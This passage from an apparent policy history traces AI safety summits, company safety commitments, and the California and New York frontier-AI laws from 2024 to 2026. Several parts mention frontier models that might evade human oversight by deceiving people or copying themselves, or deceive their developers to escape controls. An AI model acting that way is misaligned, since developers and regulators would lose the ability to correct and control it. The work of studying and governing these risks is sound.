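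Britain and South Korea held the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). No other summit came closer to putting the advocates' main fear into an official text. Countries there recognised that a frontier model might become able "to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

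Summit organisers were already dropping the word "safety" from their titles. They called this meeting the AI Seoul Summit, and the leaders' declaration listed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as goals. The British announcement of 22 May called the next meeting the "France AI Action Summit". Biden was still president and Sunak was still prime minister, though that day Sunak called the election he went on to lose. The change of title cannot have been a concession to Trump, who did not win the US election until November.

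France had its own reasons for shifting the focus from safety. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit of February 2025 to present his country as Europe's leader in AI and to promote investment, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Vice President JD Vance, speaking three weeks after Trump had revoked Biden's order, moved much further from safety. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* for GZERO Media, reported that he told the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and that he had come to talk about opportunity. According to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*, Vance also said that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" and that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.

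Sixty-one countries, including China, India and Japan, signed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. The United States and Britain did not. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the British government was concerned about national security and "global governance". A country could refuse to sign and still care about safety. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries to refuse because it found the text extremely vague, and Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

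Both governments signed again in New Delhi a year later. The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 drew about 300,000 people, and TIME considered it as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund as signatories. China is on the list, though TIME found it all but absent from the summit. The signatories agreed on wider access to AI, training for workers and energy efficiency. In a short passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", they recognised the importance of voluntary measures led by industry. They did not mention catastrophe or loss of control.

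The American delegate, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, welcomed the progress from "safety" to "action" to "impact". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy. He also said the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) took the American signature as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules. That seems right, but the signature also reflects how little the declaration required. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

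Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss president said in New Delhi that the meeting would deal with international law and commonly accepted rules, and that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. By August the plan had broadened to the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and one of its two priorities included "safe use", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

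In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone suggests several reasons for the shift between Bletchley and Paris, including changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of rivalry over AI. The change of government in the US explains Vance's speech well, but not the Paris summit's title, which the French had chosen months earlier. A simpler cause is that each host chooses its summit's subject, and Sunak could not hold later hosts to his. Poorer countries also had good reason to want a different subject, since many feared missing out on AI more than they feared the technology itself.

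### The scientific report and the network of institutes

Some of the work that began around the first two summits continued whatever the host's theme. Before the Bletchley summit ended, Sunak's government had commissioned Bengio to lead a "State of the Science" report on the most capable AI models. A minister told the UK Parliament that the report would help build a shared understanding of the models' capabilities and risks. The report became the International AI Safety Report.

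The first full edition appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and Starmer's government released another before the New Delhi summit, where Bengio presented it. According to Brookings, the second edition covers the newest abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, including AI agents. It also discusses "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Brookings found that it gives concrete detail on how to test models and openly states that the tests are immature. The report needs only a government willing to pay for it and a chair whom other scientists respect, so it is much easier to keep going than an agreement among dozens of countries, but no government has to act on its findings.

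At Seoul, governments also agreed to link their national testing institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China, which had signed at Bletchley, was not one of them. The members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as the British and American governments had done with their own institutes. Brookings wrote in March 2026 that the renamed American institute was still convening the network.

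Whittlestone, who works at a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, argues that such bodies can also appeal to governments with little interest in AI safety. Security worries helped to keep the British institute funded, and Whittlestone also points to ministers' interest in innovation, which testing serves by making it easier to identify trends in the technology and uses for it.

### The eight promises to the White House

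Companies had begun making promises before Bletchley. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave Biden's White House eight voluntary commitments, under which they would:

1. have people inside and outside the company red-team their models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control;
2. share information about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards with governments and other companies;
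3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from their own staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
7. carry out research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. use AI to work on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

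Eight more companies, among them Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies meant the promises to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. But the White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items taken from the original wording, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them, working separately, scored each of the 16 companies on its public documents. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 decisions, and the team settled the rest.

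The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest with 13. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 for those that joined in September.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives the average as 22.9 per cent at one point, which does not match its scores for individual companies.) Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outside testers, averaging 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with government, because of their agreements with the American testing institute. All 16 published something about what their models could do, which a company selling a model would want to do anyway.

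A zero here means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight headings, and they have good reason to say little about how they protect their models' weights. Some items also did not fit every signatory. Several companies scored full marks on watermarking because they made no sound or image models, while others had no frontier model whose weights needed protecting. The scores are therefore better evidence of how little the public could verify than of how many promises the companies broke.

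The evidence stops on 31 December 2024, three weeks before Biden left office. Whatever the shortfall was, it had built up under Biden, who had asked for the promises, so Trump's return to office cannot have caused it.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies made more demanding promises at the Seoul summit. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, meaning a plan for managing severe risks, before the Paris summit. The companies included most of the leading American developers, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

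In its framework, each company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and explain how it would stay below those thresholds. If it could not stay below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies could revise their approach later, but would publish their reasons. Each chose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate".

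The deadline for the Seoul promise fell in February 2025, after Sunak and Biden had both left office, so it is a fair test of whether the promises depended on their sponsors. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in the days before the Paris summit, though Trump had just revoked Biden's order and Vance was about to dismiss the subject. By then, four more companies had joined the original sixteen. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks, so eight of the twenty signatories had not produced one. Anthropic and OpenAI had written theirs in 2023, so the Seoul promise partly confirmed what they were already doing.

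Eleven of the twelve frameworks covered the security of model weights, the subject on which companies had disclosed least to the public under the White House commitments. This is some progress, at least on paper, and part of it came after the change of president.

The frameworks were weaker than the Seoul commitments implied. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who could order a pause. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, although the Seoul commitments had asked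 for thresholds that people could check.

Those percentages depend on a demanding standard. Nuclear operators have had decades to learn how to manage risk, and Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. They scored companies' written commitments rather than their practices, so a company with good habits but a vague document would do badly. Comparing the companies with each other is more useful. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

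They also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. This went against the intent of the Seoul promise and may have violated its terms, since the companies had agreed to explain such changes publicly.

Companies weakened their promises further in 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some made a pause depend on what their competitors did. The index singled out the third version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and urged the company to restore its earlier pledge. It also recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisers. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, still had no framework more than a year after the deadline, and the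 institute told Mistral to publish a full one.

The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, and some of the seven experts who graded the companies share its views. Their grades, from a C+ for Anthropic to an F for Mistral, deserve some caution for that reason. But anyone can check how the pause pledges changed by comparing successive versions of the companies' documents.

### Rivals, new laws and the change of government

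The companies' behaviour did not change when government policy did. They were already falling short of their promises under Biden and Sunak, and most of the large American developers met the Seoul deadline under Trump. By 2026 the American centre had testing agreements with more companies than under Biden.

Competition better explains what happened to the promise that weakened most, which was each company's pledge at Seoul to hold back its own dangerous model whatever the others did. A company that stops work alone loses ground if its rivals carry on, and companies had more to lose as models improved and the sums at stake grew. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But as the Future of Life Institute points out, they all made this conditional on well-funded companies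 in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

The loss of their government sponsors may have mattered indirectly. It was easier in 2023 for a company to promise to stop, because it had some reason to expect that regulation would soon bind its rivals too. By 2025 Washington had no such plans. Nothing in the companies' conduct proves that this expectation influenced them, but the text of the White House commitments presented them as a bridge to regulation, and no federal regulation followed.

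Reputation probably explains some of the difference between companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent in Wang and colleagues' study, against 41 per cent for the rest. They also have the most money and the most capable models, so they were better able to comply and the commitments suited them better. Reputation had little effect on Mistral, which ignored a public deadline at a summit in its home country's capital. Customers put conflicting pressures on companies. Buyers want to know what a model can do, but armed forces are buyers too, and the four companies that loosened their pause pledges had also dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

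Law has had a clearer effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply by following a code that requires such a framework. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for failing to follow it. The two laws gave the Seoul promise legal force that the summits could not, but they also gave companies a reason to word their frameworks carefully and promise less, since they can be fined for breaking them.

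## State laws in California and New York

The California law that made the companies' safety frameworks a legal duty was the advocates' second attempt in that state. The first began in February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. Advocates turned to the states because Congress showed no sign of passing a law on advanced AI, and a state legislature might. They still had access to the federal government at the time, since Biden was president and his executive order on AI was three months old.

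### Fifty more places to ask

Kitschelt judged a country's input, or openness to outside demands, by factors such as how many parties compete, whether the legislature can make policy without the executive, and how easily interest groups can deal with officials. Each American state has its own legislature, governor, courts and attorney general, so a group that fails in one venue (a place where officials can make binding decisions) can take the same proposal to another.

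California is the most important state for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, and few developers could afford to stop selling to its nearly 40 million people. This put California in a much stronger position than Britain, where ministers worried that a company might withdraw from the market.

This openness also helps opponents. A bill must get through committees, two chambers and the governor, and its opponents need to block it at only one of these stages. If it passes, they can ask a court to strike it down or ask Congress to override it with federal law, which is called federal preemption.

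### SB 1047 and the campaign against it

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage or mass deaths from a biological weapon. Before training a model, they would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure they could shut it down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. It would also have made companies responsible for acting on their test results, which Biden's order had only required them to report.

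The bill's three official sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply with it.

Google, Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models, though Congress was not doing so. Others said the bill would end the release of open models, because a developer cannot shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded. This was a serious problem with the early drafts, but the later text required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. Some opponents also warned founders that they could go to prison. That warning exaggerated a perjury clause, which punished lying to the state, and few startups would have spent $100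 million on training one model.

In August, Wiener removed the perjury clause and a proposed new state agency, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He did much of this to meet objections from Anthropic, which then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The other large companies remained opposed. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

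The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and did not consider whether they were used in risky settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the law could give the public a false sense of security. Taken literally, these objections supported covering more models, which the companies had not asked for. Concern for the industry probably explains the veto better, since Newsom also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Advocates had won over the legislature but not the governor, and legislators had not overridden a veto for more than forty years.

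### The expert report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would advise him. They were Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had campaigned against SB 1047. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their models, let outsiders evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It also advised against relying on computing power alone to decide which models to regulate.

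Wiener had introduced a much narrower bill, SB 53, in January. In July he rewrote it around the experts' advice, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that their report had "perhaps" given him the green light. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored SB 53, and the Secure AI Project replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Anthropic supported the bill. The Senate passed the final version 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) called it the first US law on frontier AI safety.

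California's SB 53 defines two tiers of developer, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases such a model, describing the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved.

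Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it. If a company changes its framework significantly, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. At Seoul the companies had only promised to explain such changes. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

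The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The dangers it lists include help with biological weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and a model "evading the control" of its developer. This put the advocates' main fear into law less than nine months after Trump revoked the order that had first described it.

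In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the law mostly made an existing practice compulsory, which helps explain why it met less resistance than SB 1047.

### New York begins with a tougher bill

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 took its final shape. It was closer to SB 1047, since it barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered some cheaper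 models trained on the output of those models.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. She complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the entire original article with one that copies much of California's SB 53 word for word. Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

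According to the law firm Davis Polk's comparison of the two laws, New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York will have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and will charge large developers for its costs. Those developers must also file a statement naming their owners or pay $1,000 a day. But New York's law does not protect whistleblowers.

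| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Company follows its own framework | Company follows its own framework |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Framework describes use of outside assessors | Framework describes use of outside assessors |
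| Reporting of incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for staff who work on safety risks | No |
| Start | Mostly January 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

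Advocates gave up most of the rules on what a company may do but kept the disclosure requirements. Neither state forbids a company to release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous, unless the company's framework commits it to withholding such a model, and many frameworks are vague on this point. The fines are small for companies this large. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $10 million for the worst first violations, ten times what either state now allows.

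Still, advocates gained statutes, which they had never had in Washington and which a new governor cannot revoke alone. The laws also cover the risks of using a model internally and a model's attempts to deceive its own developer, which the companies had mostly kept to themselves. New York's experience suggests that pursuing legislation in a second state may add less than one might expect. Once California had settled on a compromise, the companies could ask other states to match it, and Hochul brought New York's stricter bill into line with California's law.

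### Washington tries to stop the states

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied this moratorium to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitation, agreed with him on a five-year version but withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and only the Republican Thom Tillis voted to keep it.

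The vote is good evidence that the administration's allies were split, though the tally makes the split look larger than it was. Cruz himself voted for removal, because the compromise had collapsed and there was nothing to gain from voting with the losing side. The events before the vote are better evidence. Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, had publicly backed the moratorium, while 17 Republican governors, led by Trump's former press secretary Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had asked the Senate to drop it. In Tarrow's terms, the opening came from divided elites, and the advocates did not create it. Many of the people who saved the states' right to regulate frontier models had little interest in those models. Governors were defending their own powers, and others wanted to keep laws on child safety or faked images.

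Republican leaders tried again that autumn to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a national standard instead of "50 discordant State ones" (quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers most of what followed.

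| Date | Federal move | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive order creates a Justice Department task force to sue states and withholds some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws | No court ruling on the administration's theory |
| March 2026 | White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
| Before May 2026 | xAI and the Justice Department sue over Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Colorado replaced the act on 14 May, before any ruling |
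| June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act bars state laws on developing AI models for three years | Sponsors moved to separate, narrower bills |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that conflicting state laws give way to federal rules | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act bars new state duties on developers in three areas | Under revision |

Trump's order, like Biden's, instructs only federal agencies, and it cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued this repeatedly. He firmly opposes preemption, but events so far support him. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. By June 2026 states were "increasingly" regulating AI despite Trump's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

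Colorado shows that a federal challenge can still succeed without a ruling. Its 2024 act covered algorithms that discriminate in decisions such as hiring. The law that replaced it relies mainly on notices to the people affected, and Butler's group said it removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were not the only cause, since businesses had fought the act from the start and Colorado had already postponed it. But a state that expects a long and expensive case may weaken its own law before a court rules.

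Congress could settle the matter, and its bills have become narrower. The June draft would have required large developers to deal with catastrophic risks while stopping states from enforcing any law "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the draft's rules for frontier developers separately as the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). SB 1047 also included an audit requirement, but neither state law does.

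The bill would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, including the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Trahan now wants "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law stricter than the federal one. At a debate on 1 December, a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate still disagreed about what Congress should do (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

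Advocates have begun to use the state courts. In California only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, so in November 2026 four groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under an older unfair competition law. They asked a San Francisco court to freeze the companies' models (AP, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*, 2026). Days later Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

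### The threshold that stayed behind

The threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order was meant to be temporary, but it outlived the order in the laws of both states. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on training compute in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than the threshold. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that Kaplan's compute figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Both laws also count reinforcement learning, so the figure can fairly be compared with their threshold.

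A company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the compute threshold. A commenter on the same post guessed that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had passed it. But most of the duties apply only to the models above the threshold. If Anthropic released a Claude model trained with half that much compute, California would not require it to publish a transparency report on the model, apply its framework to the model or submit assessments of the model's internal use to the state. Anthropic would not have to report a critical incident involving the model either, although the law encourages it to.

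Whistleblower protection is the exception, because that part of SB 53 refers to general-purpose models of any size. A safety employee at Anthropic could report a danger from the smaller model and still be protected. New York's law has no such clause. Its duties to publish and report also do not apply to the smaller model, and the company has to file an ownership statement and pay its share of the costs only because of its larger models. A developer with no model above the threshold has no duties under either law, however capable its models are.

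Outsiders cannot easily check which models the laws cover, because companies usually keep their training figures secret and the transparency reports do not have to include them. The public learned of Claude's status only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied only on a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). His claim needs some caution, because the break-in involved OpenAI's agents and he said that Anthropic does not have other developers' training data. Even a lower threshold might not have brought the incident under the rules. Without deaths, injuries or enormous losses, an incident counts only if a model deceives its own developer to escape controls in a way that raises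 catastrophic risk. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25, which the EU's AI Act already uses. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. The change would add little work for Anthropic, which already publishes long reports on its models, but would bring more of the most capable models back under the law.

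In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom warned that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger, but SB 53, which he later signed, uses the same threshold. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold by regulation from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and the legislature would have to pass it. Newsom leaves office that month, so his successor will decide whether to sign or veto a new threshold.

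## From briefing officials to campaigning in public, 2025–2026

AI safety advocates lost access to the White House in January 2025 but could still approach state legislatures and members of Congress. In Kitschelt's model, activists turn to confrontation only when they have no official channels, so these advocates would have had little reason to take to the streets. The model does suggest they would try harder to build pressure from outside government. Many did, but slowly, and lost access was only one of the causes.

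Whittlestone described three options for advocates when governments have little interest in AI safety. They can try to raise that interest, either by persuading officials directly or by informing the public so that it presses officials. They can accept the current level of interest and propose measures that reduce the risks while also serving an existing government goal, such as defence against cyberattacks. Or they can prepare proposals for when a startling new capability or a serious failure makes politicians ask for them. Whittlestone wanted advocates to pursue all three at once. She added that a proposal must genuinely serve the government's other goal, not use it as a pretext for safety policy.

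### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that closed in 2025, held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years to explain the risk of catastrophe. It proposed modest measures on whistleblowers and cybersecurity that a cautious member could support, and kept ready a far more ambitious bill that would have required developers to have a licence and independent audits. Three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, though its staff conceded that they did not really know how much difference they had made.

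The centre closed because it could not raise enough money. Former staff partly blamed themselves. They had hired too quickly, some people did not suit their jobs, and disagreements about direction were part of the reason two of the founding team left early. They also blamed donors, who by their estimate gave less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding to advocacy. Donors worried that clumsy lobbying could entrench a bad law or turn AI into a partisan subject, and most of the experts they employed were researchers. American tax law also made fundraising harder, because gifts to groups that mainly lobby are not tax-deductible.

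A group that has lost its funding has a reason to blame funders, but this one also admits its own mistakes, which makes its account more credible. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the money was still going to research when Washington became less receptive to it. Losing access did not by itself produce new tactics, because donors also had to decide to pay for them.

### Security as common ground

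The easiest of Whittlestone's courses was to serve other goals, because the British and American governments had both steered their testing institutes towards national security, though only Britain put "security" in its institute's name. Advocates could do much of this honestly, because they had worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks from the start. Loss of control is harder to present as a conventional security problem, and it does not appear among the American centre's official functions.

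Leicht had warned that officials would see through a change of label, and events probably did more to revive interest than relabelling did. In May 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (*AISN #73*) linked the subject's new prominence in Washington to the release of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Some policy groups adopted the government's vocabulary more directly. In November, five weeks after Trump made "Super Intelligence" the official term for AI, the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, renamed its AI programme "Super Intelligence Policy". In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond called the subject "an urgent question of national readiness". Hammond used the term more narrowly than the president, for goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects and may soon automate their own research. Advocates could now use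 the president's term for the subject they had long worked on.

### In search of a mass audience

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the earlier letter calling for a pause, published a letter opposing the creation of superintelligent AI. It had a broader range of signatories than the 2023 letter. PR Daily's *Open letter on AI safeguards puts pressure on tech companies to respond* highlighted Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, Trump's former White House strategist.

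By March 2026 the institute had joined an even wider alliance. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) included the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, as well as a teachers' union, an actors' union and conservative family and Christian groups. The campaign group Ekō collected public signatures for it. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) aimed to make this "the largest public campaign on AI in history", and listed extinction among many complaints, including that AI was spying on readers, addicting their children and raising their energy bills.

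The Center for AI Safety changed its methods more sharply. Three years after its one-sentence statement on extinction risk, it was linked to two attempts to reach people outside the field.

The first of them, Humans First, grew out of a project the centre had set up. In March 2026 dozens of people met in a New York church hall, including Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon's, and Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the left-wing climate group Sunrise Movement. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), the cross-party experiment lasted a month. Humans First then relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer said that left and right worked too differently, even in the words they used, to share one organisation.

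In May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. Alstott of RAND had privately proposed a similar licensing scheme to congressional staff in 2023. Some conservatives called Humans First "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign, because the Center for AI Safety had received early money from Open Philanthropy. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had given the centre nothing for several years, and that Humans First was independent by the time she joined and had taken no money from him.

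The critics are right about where the group came from, but they have not shown that effective altruists still direct or fund it. Bannon had signed the statement on superintelligence months before Kremer took over. A conservative audience for the cause already existed, though advocates helped to organise it.

The centre's other campaign, Team Human, had begun by mid-October 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, described it as a public movement for an international agreement to slow down AI. In *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, Team Human asks governments to track the specialised chips that train the most powerful models and to set up an international watchdog like the one for nuclear energy. It repeats the 2025 statement's demand that nobody build AI smarter than humans until scientists agree it can be done safely and the public consents.

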